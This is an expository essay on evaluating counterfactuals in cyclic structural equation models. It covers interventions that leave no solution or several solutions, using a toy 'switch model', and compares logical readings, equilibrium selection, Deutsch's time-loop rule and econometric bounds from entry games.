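# Evaluating counterfactuals when an intervention leaves no solution or several solutions

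## Setting up the equations and counting the solutions

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if lightning had not struck, the forest would not have burned". One way to evaluate such statements is to describe the situation with equations, one for each quantity that the situation determines. To find out what would happen if X were x, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the resulting equations. Social scientists have modelled causes with equations since Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the form of the method described here in the 1990s.

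The method works as long as influence goes one way. When quantities influence each other in a loop, replacing one equation may leave a system with no solution or several, and then the equations alone do not determine what the counterfactual means. This problem can arise for anyone reasoning about interdependent quantities, or for an agent working out what would follow from its own action.

### Equations, contexts and interventions

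Joseph Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, introduces structural equations with the example of a forest fire. Three variables take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: L (lightning strikes), MD (an arsonist drops a match) and FF (the forest burns). If either event is enough to start a fire, FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, FF = min(L, MD). A structural equation sets one variable's value as a function of the others, and one can replace it without changing the other equations.

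A background variable E stands for whatever determines whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist acts, which the model does not explain. The technical literature calls background variables exogenous and the others endogenous. A context is a setting of the background variables, and a solution in a given context is an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations. In the version with max, if the context brings lightning and no match, the only solution is L = 1, MD = 0 and hence FF = 1.

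To find what would have happened without the lightning, we apply the constant intervention L←0, which replaces the equation for L with L = 0 and leaves the context and the other equations unchanged. MD is still 0, so FF = 0 and there is no forest fire. In a context with both lightning and a match, the same intervention leaves FF = 1.

Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, trace this "wiping out" of equations to the economists Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*. Galles and Pearl illustrate it with a logic circuit. Connecting the output of an OR gate to ground makes the output 0 whatever the inputs are, because the ground wire now determines the output instead of the gate. The rest of the circuit works as before. People also understand ordinary requests as changing only one mechanism, so a child told to clean his face does not jump into the swimming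 pool. The old equation must also be removed. Someone who finds a sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season, because the season no longer determines whether the sprinkler runs.

### The switch model

The forest-fire model contains no loop, so one can list its variables in an order where none depends on a later one. Starting from the context, one can then solve for each variable in turn, which gives exactly one solution. Models of this kind are recursive, and they stay recursive under any constant intervention. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) point out in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that such an intervention only removes dependencies, so it cannot create a loop.

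Plenty of systems do have loops. A thermostat measures the temperature and, through the heater, changes it; predators and prey limit each other's numbers; genes activate and repress one another. In such cases, according to *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), the loop is the mechanism itself and no artefact of the modelling. A very small example is enough to show what can happen. Call it the switch model. A takes the values 0, 1 and 2, B and C take the values 0 and 1, and the equations are:

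- A = 0
- B = C
- C = 0 if A = 0; C = 1 − B if A = 1; C = B if A = 2

A determines whether and how C depends on B. When A is 0, C does not depend on B; when A is 1, C is the opposite of B; and when A is 2, C equals B. There are no background variables, so there is only one context.

| Intervention | Equations left for B and C | Solutions (A, B, C) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | B = C, C = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
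| A←0 | B = C, C = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| A←1 | B = C, C = 1 − B | none | 0 |
| A←2 | B = C, C = B | (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) | 2 |

Under A←1, B would have to both equal C and differ from it, so there is no solution. Under A←2, the two remaining equations both reduce to B = C, so there are two solutions, one with B and C both 0 and one with both 1.

Solving the original model does not reveal that some interventions leave no solution or several, and trying a few interventions at random would probably miss this too. There are 36 ways to set some, all or none of the three variables to constants, and 34 of them leave exactly one solution. The two exceptions are A←1 and A←2 with B and C both left free. Setting B as well breaks the loop. For example, A←1 with B←0 leaves C = 1 as the only solution.

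The same thing happens with ordinary linear equations. Bongers and colleagues give the example x₁ = x₂ + e₁, x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂, x₃ = −x₁ + e₃, where the e's are random disturbances. Substituting the last equation into the middle one cancels x₁ and gives x₂ = e₂ + e₃, which determines the other two values. If an intervention sets x₃ to 1, the remaining equations, x₁ = x₂ + e₁ and x₂ = x₁ + 1 + e₂, have a solution only if e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero for normally distributed disturbances. The intervention removes the feedback through x₃, which had been cancelling the loop between x₁ and x₂. Setting x₂ to 1 as well restores a solution, with x₁ = 1 + e₁.

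So one has to count the solutions again after each intervention. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, repeats this requirement for anyone who uses cyclic models to predict the effects of interventions. It also helps to distinguish the equations from their solutions, as Bongers and colleagues do in their definitions. A←1 is a well-defined operation on the switch model's equations, even though no assignment satisfies the result. Where several assignments satisfy the result of an intervention, Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, describes the outcome as a set of possible new scenarios arising from a single, fully described old one. "If A were 2, B would be 1" is true in one of the two scenarios and false in the other, so its truth depends on how the counterfactual is read, which the equations do not determine.

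### Three classes of model

In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, Halpern sorts models into three nested classes. The smallest contains the recursive models. The next contains the unique-solution models, in which every constant intervention, on any number of variables including none, leaves exactly one solution in every context. The largest, the class of general models, also includes models that some intervention leaves with no solution or several. The switch model belongs only to this largest class.

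Recursive models are all unique-solution models, but the converse fails. Halpern shows this with a loop of two variables that take the values −1, 0 and 1:

X = Y, Y = −X

Untouched, the equations require X = −X, so X and Y are both 0. Set X to x, and the equation for X is gone; what remains gives Y = −x. Set Y to y, and X = y. Set both and there is nothing left to solve. Every case has exactly one solution, although X depends on Y and Y on X. (The same loop turns up in disguise in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025), as a = 2b modulo 3 and b = a. There the value 2 does the work of −1.)

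The result depends on 0 being an allowed value. If X and Y can only be −1 or 1, the equations have no solution even without an intervention. A←1 creates the same problem in the switch model, because if we write −1 in place of 0 there, "C is the opposite of B" becomes C = −B. Whether a loop is harmless therefore depends on the ranges of the variables and the exact functions, as well as the pattern of arrows.

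The number of solutions can also depend on the context. The 2025 paper on cyclic functional models gives another loop, over the values 0 and 1, in which x₁ = x₂, while x₂ equals x₁ if a background variable u is 0 and the opposite of x₁ if u is 1. There are two solutions at u = 0 and none at u = 1. If the two contexts are equally likely, the average number of solutions is exactly one, even though neither context has exactly one solution. This is why the definition of a unique-solution model requires one solution in each context separately.

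Some researchers do not allow general models. Galles and Pearl's definition of a causal model requires a unique solution both before and after any intervention. This rules out, for example, the pair x = y ∨ u and y = x ∨ u (∨ means "or"), because when u = 0 both variables can be 0 or both can be 1. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) instead restrict the equations. In *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, they prove that a unique solution exists, with or without loops, whenever the equations form a contraction, meaning that applying them to any two assignments shrinks the distance between the two by at least a fixed factor. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Halpern's loop has a unique solution even though it does not shrink distances at all.

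### What a solution may stand for

A solution to a recursive model is easy to picture because the values can be worked out from the context one at a time, with causes before their effects. A model with a loop has no such order, so it is unclear why an assignment that satisfies all the equations should describe anything that happens.

Wold and Strotz answered that a system of interdependent equations either approximates an underlying causal chain or describes the equilibrium state of one. Halpern takes up the equilibrium idea. The variables depend on each other, like supply and demand or the numbers of rabbits and wolves, and changing one may change the rest. The solutions are the states in which everything is in balance, so several equilibria mean several solutions, and no equilibrium means no solution. (*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* attributes a stricter view to the two economists, on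 which a cyclic system needs a unique and stable equilibrium to have a causal interpretation at all.)

A standard pair of equations from economics, which Galles and Pearl use, shows how an intervention looks on this reading. The quantity q that households demand depends on the price p and on income; the price depends on the quantity demanded and on wages:

q = b₁p + d₁i + u₁, p = b₂q + d₂w + u₂

Here i is income, w is the wage rate, and u₁ and u₂ stand for everything else. Unless b₁b₂ = 1, exactly one pair of price and quantity satisfies both equations, and that pair is the market equilibrium. If a government fixes the price, the second equation no longer applies, and the first determines the quantity.

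The other interpretation adds time. Halpern replaces each variable with a series of variables, one for each moment, and lets the values at each moment depend on earlier ones. The result is recursive, since nothing depends on its own future. If the values eventually stabilize, one would expect the stable values to solve the original, timeless equations. Halpern adds that if the values do not stabilize, the original equations have no solution (the "not" is evidently missing from Halpern's sentence).

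That is right only if the values fail to stabilize from every starting point, as Halpern's own loop shows. Suppose each variable takes, at each step, the value its equation gives from the previous step's values. Starting from X = 1, Y = 1, the pair goes to (1, −1), then (−1, −1), then (−1, 1), and then back to (1, 1). This cycle never reaches (0, 0), but (0, 0) is still a solution, and a process that starts there stays there.

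Ni gives the general rule for a linear loop of two variables, X = aY plus a disturbance and Y = bX plus a disturbance. The loop has one solution whenever ab differs from 1, but step-by-step adjustment reaches it from every starting point only if ab lies strictly between −1 and 1. In Halpern's loop ab is −1, just outside that range. By Ni's corresponding condition for continuous time, the variables in the same two equations, taken over the real numbers, settle at (0, 0) if they adjust gradually instead of in jumps. The equations and their solution are the same in both cases, but the equations don't specify how the variables adjust. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, make the same point with a thermostat. If a digital thermostat is tuned too aggressively, its valve swings back and forth, wider each time, even though the settling point has not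 moved.

The switch model fits this picture fairly well. When A is 0, B and C settle at (0, 0) within two steps, wherever they start. When A is 1, they cycle through all four combinations forever, and there is no resting state. When A is 2, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are resting states, and a pair that starts in one stays there. If the pair starts at (0, 1), the outcome depends on the order of updates. If B updates first, the pair ends at (1, 1); if C updates first, it ends at (0, 0); if both update at once, they swap values forever.

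Galles and Pearl require a single solution because, they argue, a deterministic system in equilibrium can be in only one state once the model includes all the relevant background conditions. They therefore take a second equilibrium as a sign that the model omits something, often the system's previous state. This explanation works well for A←2. Real loops of this type exist (Desai and colleagues mention bistable loops, which have two equilibria for the same inputs, each attracting nearby states), and if we knew where such a loop started and how it updates, we could tell where it ended up. Information about the past doesn't help with A←1, however, because no values of B and C satisfy the equations.

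## Evaluating the counterfactual when several solutions remain

The intervention A←2 leaves the switch model with two solutions, and B is 1 in only one of them. We can call "if A were 2, B would be 1" true only when B = 1 in both solutions, or we can call it true when B = 1 in at least one. Logicians have a standard reading for each requirement. Both readings leave both solutions in place, so people who want a more definite answer have to narrow the set of solutions or assign probabilities to them.

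### The two readings

On the all-solutions reading, written [X←x]φ, the counterfactual is true if φ holds in every solution that the intervention leaves in the given context. φ can be any simple or compound statement about the values of the variables. On the some-solution reading, written ⟨X←x⟩φ, the counterfactual is true if φ holds in at least one of those solutions. The all-solutions reading is close to the English "if X were x, φ would be true", and the some-solution reading is close to "if X were x, φ might be true".

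Each reading can be defined in terms of the other. φ holds in at least one solution exactly when it is not the case that "not φ" holds in every solution, so ⟨X←x⟩φ means the same as ¬[X←x]¬φ (¬ is "not"). Likewise, [X←x]φ means the same as ¬⟨X←x⟩¬φ. Logicians call such a pair duals. When there is exactly one solution, as in a recursive model, the two readings agree, so there is no need to choose between them.

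After A←2 the two readings give different answers:

| Statement φ | True in all solutions? | True in some solution? |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | no | yes |
| B = 1 | no | yes |
| B = 0 or B = 1 | yes | yes |
| B = C | yes | yes |
| B = 1 and C = 0 | no | no |

Each reading blocks an inference that people might make without thinking. On the all-solutions reading, "B = 0 or B = 1" is true although neither "B = 0" nor "B = 1" is true. On the some-solution reading, "B = 1" and "C = 0" are each true, but their conjunction is false because no single solution contains both. Someone who planned for several "might" statements to hold together could therefore be planning for a state that the equations rule out.

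The all-solutions reading gives up conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any φ, either φ would be true if X were x, or ¬φ would be. Robert Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals supports this principle and David Lewis's does not. Halpern traces the difference to Stalnaker's assumption, in effect, that exactly one world is closest to ours among those where the antecedent is true. Lewis allows ties, and two solutions behave like a tie. The some-solution reading keeps the principle as long as there is a solution, but only by making "B would be 1" and "B would be 0" both true, so it is no good as an account of "would".

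A weaker principle still holds on the all-solutions reading. In every solution after A←2, B either is 1 or isn't. *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (Barbero and Sandu, 2019) distinguishes the two principles in the same way. Its "causal team" is a set of assignments, each of which may, for all we know, describe the actual state. A counterfactual is true of the team if its consequent holds throughout the team after the intervention. The strong principle, conditional excluded middle, fails there even for recursive models, since we may not know which assignment describes the actual state. So its failure doesn't by itself show that a model has a loop.

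The table also depends on how we interpret "or". In work from 2000, Halpern defined truth only for simple statements such as [X←x](Y = y) and built compound statements from these, so a disjunction was true if at least one of its halves was true. By that rule, "B = 0 or B = 1" would be false after A←2, even though B has no other possible values. Halpern later noted that the rule works only where solutions are unique. When there are several solutions, we have to evaluate the disjunction within each one, then check whether it holds in all of them. Halpern's axioms for general models are correct only under this later rule.

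When an intervention leaves several solutions, simple statements no longer suffice. Halpern proved that in unique-solution models any compound statement can be translated into a combination of simple ones, but this is not always possible in general models. For example, A←2 leaves two solutions, in which (B, C) is (0, 0) or (1, 1). If the two solutions were instead (0, 1) and (1, 0), no simple statement about B alone or C alone would distinguish this pair from the first, because none is true in both solutions of either pair. A compound statement such as B = C does distinguish them, since it is true in both solutions of the first pair and in neither of the second.

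### Using both readings to define causes

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, use the two readings side by side. Their subject is actual causation, for instance whether the lightning caused this particular forest fire. In outline, X = x caused φ if changing X would have made φ false, where one may also hold some other variables at chosen values. (This allowance covers cases with a backup cause, such as a second fire that would have burned down the house anyway.)

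Most of the paper concerns recursive models, but an appendix extends the definition to models with loops. A context there no longer determines what actually happened, so Halpern and Pearl evaluate causes relative to a full list of actual values. X = x is then a cause of φ if:

- X = x and φ are both actually true;
- for some other value x′ and some setting W←w′ of other variables, φ is false in *at least one* solution after X←x′ and W←w′;
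- with the same W←w′ but X kept at x, φ is true in *every* solution, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values;
- no smaller set of variables than X meets these conditions.

Changing the cause therefore only has to make φ fail in at least one solution, while keeping the cause has to make φ hold in all of them. Halpern and Pearl call this the most natural generalization of their definition, but say they had not checked it on examples, partly because the standard examples have no loops.

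In the switch model, the actual state is A = B = C = 0. Halpern and Pearl's definition makes A = 0 a cause of B = 0, because B might be 1 if A were 2, and B is certain to be 0 if A is kept at 0. That seems right, since A = 0 holds C at 0, which in turn holds B at 0. If Halpern and Pearl had required φ (here, B = 0) to fail in every solution after the change, A←2 would not have shown that A = 0 is a cause, because B stays 0 in one of the two solutions.

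If the equation for A is changed to A = 2 and the actual state is (2, 0, 0), then A = 2 is not a cause of B = 0, because it does not guarantee that B = 0. But B = 0 and C = 0 are causes of each other, because each variable takes the other's value when A = 2. Perhaps we should expect mutual causes in a feedback loop, but they don't explain why B and C are both 0 rather than both 1, and the definition identifies no cause outside the loop that would.

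### Picking out one solution

The most direct way to get a definite answer is to follow Stalnaker and count one solution as the closest. "Would" and "might" then coincide again, and conditional excluded middle holds again. For A←2, the obvious candidate is (2, 0, 0), which differs from the actual state (0, 0, 0) only in A, while (2, 1, 1) differs in all three values. If the closest solution is the one that changes the fewest values, B would be 0.

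Ranking solutions by their closeness to the actual state adds an assumption to the equations, and sometimes it doesn't settle which solution to use. Suppose a market has room for only one of two firms. In one solution only firm 1 enters, and in another only firm 2 does. If neither is in the market now, both solutions differ from the actual state in exactly one firm's decision, so they tie and any choice between them would be arbitrary.

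Economists call a rule for choosing among several solutions an equilibrium selection rule. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) defines it as a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes and may give a positive probability only to equilibria, so choosing a single solution for certain is a special case. A rule learned from past behaviour helps with a counterfactual only if it would survive the intervention. In *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, Canen and Song (2020) study the common shortcut of predicting a policy's effect by extrapolating the relationship observed so far. They prove, for games in which players have private information, that the shortcut agrees with a full equilibrium prediction if the selection rule satisfies an invariance condition. The condition holds automatically when there is only one equilibrium, but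 when there are several it is an extra assumption about how people would behave under an untried policy.

If the equations describe the resting states of a process, the starting state may determine which solution the process reaches. In the switch model's actual state, B and C are both 0, so they stay at 0 after A←2. Counting changed values gives the same answer, but this justification is better because it is based on what the system would do.

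It also makes the counterfactual depend on how A came to be 2. Suppose someone holds B at 1 while setting A to 2, and then releases B. The equations are now the same as after A←2 alone, but C has meanwhile changed to 1, so B and C both stay at 1. "If A were 2, B would be 0" is therefore true when only A is set, but false when B is temporarily held at 1 as well. That is a fair description of a bistable system, but the user has to supply the starting state and the updating rule along with the equations.

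Some systems have no starting state. The standard example is a hypothetical closed timelike curve, a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a bit on such a path that can consistently be 0, 1, or any probabilistic mixture of the two. In ordinary physics an initial condition would determine the bit's value, but here no boundary condition could.

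### Keeping what actually happened

In a different approach, the indeterminacy comes from individual equations rather than from loops. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) uses graphs without loops but allows multi-valued functions, so an equation may permit several values for a variable given the values of its causes.

Beckers's example is a patient who is certain to die if untreated and may or may not recover if treated. She is not treated and dies. If X is treatment and Y is recovery, then Y = 0 when X = 0, and Y may be 0 or 1 when X = 1. The intervention X←1 leaves two solutions, so if she had been treated, she might have recovered and she might not have. An ordinary deterministic model would need a background variable that determines whether the treatment would have worked on her. Beckers thinks we are often not entitled to assume such a variable exists.

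What happened in the actual world can still narrow the set of solutions. Before intervening, Beckers replaces each equation with an "actualized refinement" that, for the inputs that actually occurred, permits only the output that actually followed. Suppose a gambler bets on tails and the coin lands heads. The toss does not depend on the bet, so the refined model keeps the coin at heads, and she would have won if she had bet on heads. Without the refinement, the coin could land either way, and she only might have won. For the untreated patient, the refinement changes nothing, because what happened without treatment does not show what the treatment would have done.

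Suppose instead that the patient was treated and recovered. On Beckers's account, it is true that if she were treated, she would recover. On Beckers's reading of Barbero's related system, this is not true, because that system preserves the actual values only of variables that are not downstream of the intervention, which leaves her recovery open again. Beckers counts this against Barbero's system. Causal inference researchers consider it fundamental that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, a principle they call consistency.

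The all-solutions reading of a model with loops has the same defect. If A is in fact 2 and B and C are in fact both 1, then [A←2](B = 1) is still false, because the definition requires B = 1 in every solution in the context, regardless of which one is actual. This seems a strong reason to make the counterfactual's truth depend partly on the actual state.

It is less clear that multi-valued functions can replace loops altogether. We could imitate A←2 by letting B be 0 or 1 when A is 2 and having C copy B. That gives the right two solutions. But in the original model, setting C to 1 makes B equal to 1 as well, and in the imitation it has no effect on B. If we let B copy C instead, the same problem arises when we set B. A graph without loops can carry the influence in one direction only. (Nor could we include A = 1, because Beckers requires at least one permitted value for every combination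 of inputs.)

The two ideas are closely related formally. Beckers credits Joris Mooij with observing that one can write a multi-valued equation as an ordinary one in which X depends on itself: X = X if the value of X is permitted, and X = X + 1 otherwise. The solutions of this equation are exactly the permitted values.

Multi-valued models also extend naturally to probabilities. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers takes the weights from the model's conditional probabilities. If 70 percent of such patients recover when treated, the untreated patient would have recovered with probability 0.7 if treated. Beckers proves that this account is equivalent to two other recent ones. However, the account applies only to loop-free models that include all the relevant causes, and the switch model's equations contain no probabilities to supply the weights.

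### Weighting the solutions equally

Without such probabilities, the natural fallback is to treat all solutions alike. The best-known rule of this kind comes from the physics of time loops. Deutsch (1991), in *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, considers a bit with initial value x that meets an older version of itself, with value y. The meeting changes the younger bit to x + y, counted modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The younger bit then travels back in time and becomes the older one, so consistency requires

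y = x + y (modulo 2).

If x = 1, no value of y works, and if x = 0, both values do. The same happens in the switch model under A←1 and A←2, respectively. With n such bits, all starting at 0, there are 2ⁿ solutions, and the initial data do not determine which one occurs.

In quantum mechanics the looping bit can also be in a mixture of 0 and 1, with weight p on 0. For x = 0, every value of p gives a consistent state. Deutsch proposes choosing the consistent state with the greatest entropy, roughly the one that contains the least information, which gives p = 1/2. Applied to the switch model, this rule would make B equal to 1 with probability 1/2 if A were 2.

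Deutsch bases the rule on his view that knowledge can come only from processes such as evolution and rational thought. A time loop could violate this principle if a traveller showed a mathematician the proof of a theorem, the mathematician published it, and the traveller learned it from the publication before setting out. Nobody would ever have thought of the proof. A state of greatest entropy brings in no independent information that could amount to knowledge without such a source. This argument concerns time loops and has no obvious counterpart for thermostats or markets. The rule also does not always average over the classical solutions. If a looping number has to equal f of itself and f is invertible, the rule makes every number equally likely, including those that do not satisfy the equation.

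Not all physicists have accepted Deutsch's rule. *Treating Time Travel Quantum Mechanically* (2014) sets it aside as an inessential addition and suggests that a little noise might remove the ambiguity without it. *Information Flow of quantum states interacting with closed timelike curves* (2010) argues for how this could happen. It treats the loop as a long series of repetitions, whose final state can depend on the initial one. A small amount of decoherence, the leaking of quantum information into the surroundings, removes that dependence and leaves the state that Deutsch's rule selects. On this account, the equal weights follow from decoherence, so the rule is no longer a separate postulate.

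Noise in an ordinary system need not be so symmetrical. Suppose random disturbances knock B and C from one resting state to the other after A←2. If the pair leaves each state at the same rate, it spends half its time in each. If it leaves (0, 0) at twice the rate it leaves (1, 1), it spends two thirds of its time at (1, 1). The equations for A, B and C are the same in both cases.

The probabilities that equal weights give also depend on which other variables the model includes. Suppose we add two variables D and E to the switch model, neither of which influences A, B or C. D equals E, and E equals D if B = 1 and 0 if B = 0. After A←2, the model has one solution with B = 0, in which D and E are both 0, and two with B = 1, in which D and E are both 0 or both 1. Weighting these solutions equally raises the probability of B = 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, only because we described some consequences of B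 in more detail.

Barbero and Sandu face the weighting problem in their causal teams, where the probability of a statement is the share of assignments in which it is true. When an intervention leaves several solutions, one could add them all to the team, but they see no general criterion for deciding whether all the solutions should have equal weight. Adding them all can even change the probabilities of the background conditions. Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and an intervention leaves two solutions in one and one in the other. The new team has three members, so the context with two solutions now has probability 2/3, although the intervention did not act on the background conditions. Barbero and Sandu's alternative is to let the intervention produce several separate teams, one for each possible outcome, and to call a counterfactual true if it holds in all of them. This avoids the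 need for weights by returning to a form of the all-solutions reading.

### Reporting only bounds

Econometricians have worked with several solutions for decades, and many of them now decline to choose weights. Their standard example is the market with two firms. In the version in *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019), each firm enters if its profit would not be negative. Firm 1 would earn e₁ on its own and loses θ₁ if firm 2 enters too, and likewise for firm 2. With F₁ and F₂ equal to 1 for a firm that enters and 0 for one that stays out:

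F₁ = 1 exactly if e₁ − θ₁F₂ ≥ 0, F₂ = 1 exactly if e₂ − θ₂F₁ ≥ 0

This is a loop, and its solutions are the game's pure-strategy equilibria, in which no firm randomizes. If each firm could profit alone but not alongside the other, there are two solutions, and either firm may be the one that enters. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete. Economists had previously made simplifying assumptions to remove the second equilibrium, but Tamer analysed the model with both.

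Some numbers show what this achieves. Suppose that after some reform e₁ and e₂ would be independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and that θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.5. Then:

| Solutions | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither firm enters | e₁ and e₂ both below 0 | 4/16 |
| both enter | both at least 0.5 | 1/16 |
| only firm 1 enters | e₁ ≥ 0 and e₂ < 0, or e₁ ≥ 0.5 and 0 ≤ e₂ < 0.5 | 5/16 |
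| only firm 2 enters | the same with the firms exchanged | 5/16 |
| either firm, but not both | both from 0 up to 0.5 | 1/16 |

The probability that firm 1 alone would enter is at least 5/16, and at most 6/16 if firm 1 always wins the contested cases. These bounds correspond to the two readings. The lower bound is the probability of a context in which "only firm 1 enters" is true in all solutions, and the upper bound is the probability of a context in which it is true in some solution. Other questions have exact answers. For example, exactly one firm enters with probability 11/16, because the two solutions in the contested cases agree on the number of firms.

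One can narrow the range by stating further assumptions openly. *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation* (2026) allows any selection rule, but also shows how to add restrictions, such as treating the two pure equilibria symmetrically. In the example, that would put the probability for firm 1 at 11/32. The paper also includes a third equilibrium, in which both firms randomize. This widens some of the ranges, because two randomizing firms may both enter or both stay out. The probability that exactly one firm enters then ranges from 21/32 to 22/32, instead of being exactly 22/32.

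Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, turn this into a general method. They compute the set of possible outcomes for each setting of the unobserved conditions, which gives a probability distribution over sets of outcomes rather than single outcomes. Since the data may not determine the firms' profit functions either, they repeat this for every profit function that fits, then add the statistical uncertainty. They apply the method to airlines' decisions about which routes to serve, asking for instance how likely it is that no carrier would serve a market. The computation took less than an hour on consumer hardware.

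How informative the bounds are depends on how much the contexts vary. In the entry game the bounds are tight because contested cases are rare. The switch model has a single context, which is contested, so the bounds on the probability that B would be 1 if A were 2 are 0 and 1. The method also works only if every case has at least one solution, so Kline and Tamer require a notion of equilibrium under which every game has one. Pure-strategy equilibrium does not always meet that requirement.

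## Evaluating the counterfactual when no solution remains

The intervention A←1 leaves the switch model with the equations B = C and C = 1 − B, which no values of B and C satisfy. On the all-solutions reading, a counterfactual is false only if its consequent fails in some solution. Since there are no solutions here, "if A were 1, B would be 0", "if A were 1, B would be 1" and "if A were 1, B would be both 0 and 1" are all true. Logicians call a statement about all solutions vacuously true when there are none.

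The some-solution reading makes the same statements false, because it requires a solution in which the consequent holds. Even "if A were 1, A might be 1" is false. When a solution exists, whatever holds in all solutions also holds in some, so "would" implies "might". This implication fails after A←1, where "B would be 0" is true but "B might be 0" is false.

### Requiring a solution to exist

The smallest repair is to add a condition to the all-solutions reading. On the resulting existence-plus-all reading, a counterfactual is true if the intervention leaves at least one solution and φ holds in all of them.

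Halpern's language can already express this. Let *true* stand for a statement that holds under any assignment, such as "B = 0 or B ≠ 0", and *false* for its negation. Every solution satisfies *true*, so ⟨X←x⟩*true* holds exactly when there is a solution. No solution satisfies *false*, so [X←x]*false* holds exactly when there is none. The existence-plus-all reading of "if X were x, φ would be true" is therefore

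⟨X←x⟩*true* ∧ [X←x]φ

where ∧ means "and". For "B would be 0", the three readings compare as follows:

| Reading | A←0 | A←1 | A←2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all solutions | true | true, vacuously | false |
| some solution | true | false | true |
| existence plus all | true | false | false |

The added condition makes "If A were 1, A would be 1" false, although it looks trivially true and one of Halpern's axioms guarantees it. The condition also affects "might" statements. On Halpern's two readings, "φ might be true" means the same as "it is not the case that φ would be false". If we keep that equivalence, making every "would" statement false makes every "might" statement true, so after A←1 it is true both that B might be 0 and that B might be 1. According to Vander Laan's *Counterpossibles and Similarity*, Lewis considered this combination for impossible antecedents as an alternative to making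 all the "would" statements true. To make both kinds of statement false after A←1, one has to use existence-plus-all for "would" and the some-solution reading for "might". The two are then no longer duals, but "would" implies "might" again.

Treating "all" as implying existence has an old precedent. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, point out that Scotus, Ockham and Buridan took "every P is Q" to entail "some P is Q". They therefore counted "every unicorn is hornless" as false because there are no unicorns, which is the same reason modern logic counts it as true.

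### Leaving the case undefined or discarding it

One could instead give the counterfactual no truth value. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, discusses a view of this kind, on which a counterfactual presupposes that its antecedent is possible, and finds it too drastic. Someone explaining how we can tell that whales are not fish may sensibly say "if whales were fish, they would behave quite differently", even if everyone present agrees that whales could not have been fish.

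The proposal is more attractive for equations, since "undefined" resembles the error a solver returns when it finds no solution. But it requires rules for compound statements. The first half of "A is 0, or B would be 0 if A were 1" is true, and the rules must settle whether that makes the whole statement true. "Undefined" should also remain distinct from the verdict on ties, so that people can tell whether there is no solution or more than one. In *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973), Lewis describes an account, built on a method of Bas van Fraassen's, that leaves a counterfactual without a truth value when its consequent is true in some of the closest worlds and false in others. By that rule, "if A were 2, B would be 1" also has no truth value, but because there are two solutions rather than none.

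For models in which no intervention leaves more than one solution, Barbero and Sandu suggest discarding the contexts in which the altered equations have no solution. We can get such a model from the switch model by dropping the value A = 2 and adding a background variable u, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When A is 1, C is the opposite of B if u = 1, as before, but C is 0 if u = 0. The intervention A←1 then leaves one solution at u = 0, with B = 0, and none at u = 1. If we discard the context u = 1, "if A were 1, B would be 0" is true throughout the remaining team.

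But then "if A were 1, u would be 0" is also true, although A has no influence on u in the model. Discarding the contexts that have no solution treats the intervention as evidence about the background. The result describes only the cases that have a solution, which here are half of all cases.

Discarding contexts also doesn't help when none are left. If we know that u is 1, the team after A←1 is empty. Barbero and Sandu prove that an empty team satisfies every formula of their basic language, so these formulas are vacuously true again. Their probabilistic statements, however, require a non-empty team. In the empty team, "B = 0" is true, but "the probability that B = 0 is at least one half" is false. Anyone who switches between the two kinds of statement therefore also switches, perhaps without noticing, between accepting vacuous truth and requiring that a solution exist.

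### Rejecting the model

Econometricians have often treated a missing solution as a fault in the model. Monfort, Gourieroux and Laffont (1980), in *Coherency Conditions in Simultaneous Linear Equation Models with Endogenous Switching Regimes*, give necessary and sufficient conditions, which they call coherency conditions, for a model made of linear pieces to have a well-defined reduced form. A reduced form is a rule that gives the outcome from the background quantities alone. Lewbel (2007), in *Coherency and Completeness of Structural Models Containing a Dummy Endogenous Variable*, calls a model coherent and complete if every setting of the covariates, parameters and errors yields exactly one outcome.

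A small change to the market with two firms shows what these conditions exclude. In the original game, each firm loses money if the other enters. Suppose instead that firm 2 is an imitator, which gains 0.5 if firm 1 is present, while firm 1 still loses 0.5 if firm 2 is present:

F₁ = 1 exactly if e₁ − 0.5F₂ ≥ 0, F₂ = 1 exactly if e₂ + 0.5F₁ ≥ 0

If e₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and e₂ between −0.5 and 0, firm 1 enters exactly when firm 2 stays out, and firm 2 enters exactly when firm 1 does. The equations reduce to F₁ = 1 − F₂ and F₂ = F₁, the same clash as after A←1. If e₁ and e₂ are again independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, this happens in 1/16 of cases, so the probabilities of the four possible outcomes add up to 15/16. A statistician can't use these probabilities to fit the model to data if the method needs the probability of each outcome, and Lewbel notes that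 many estimators require coherence and completeness.

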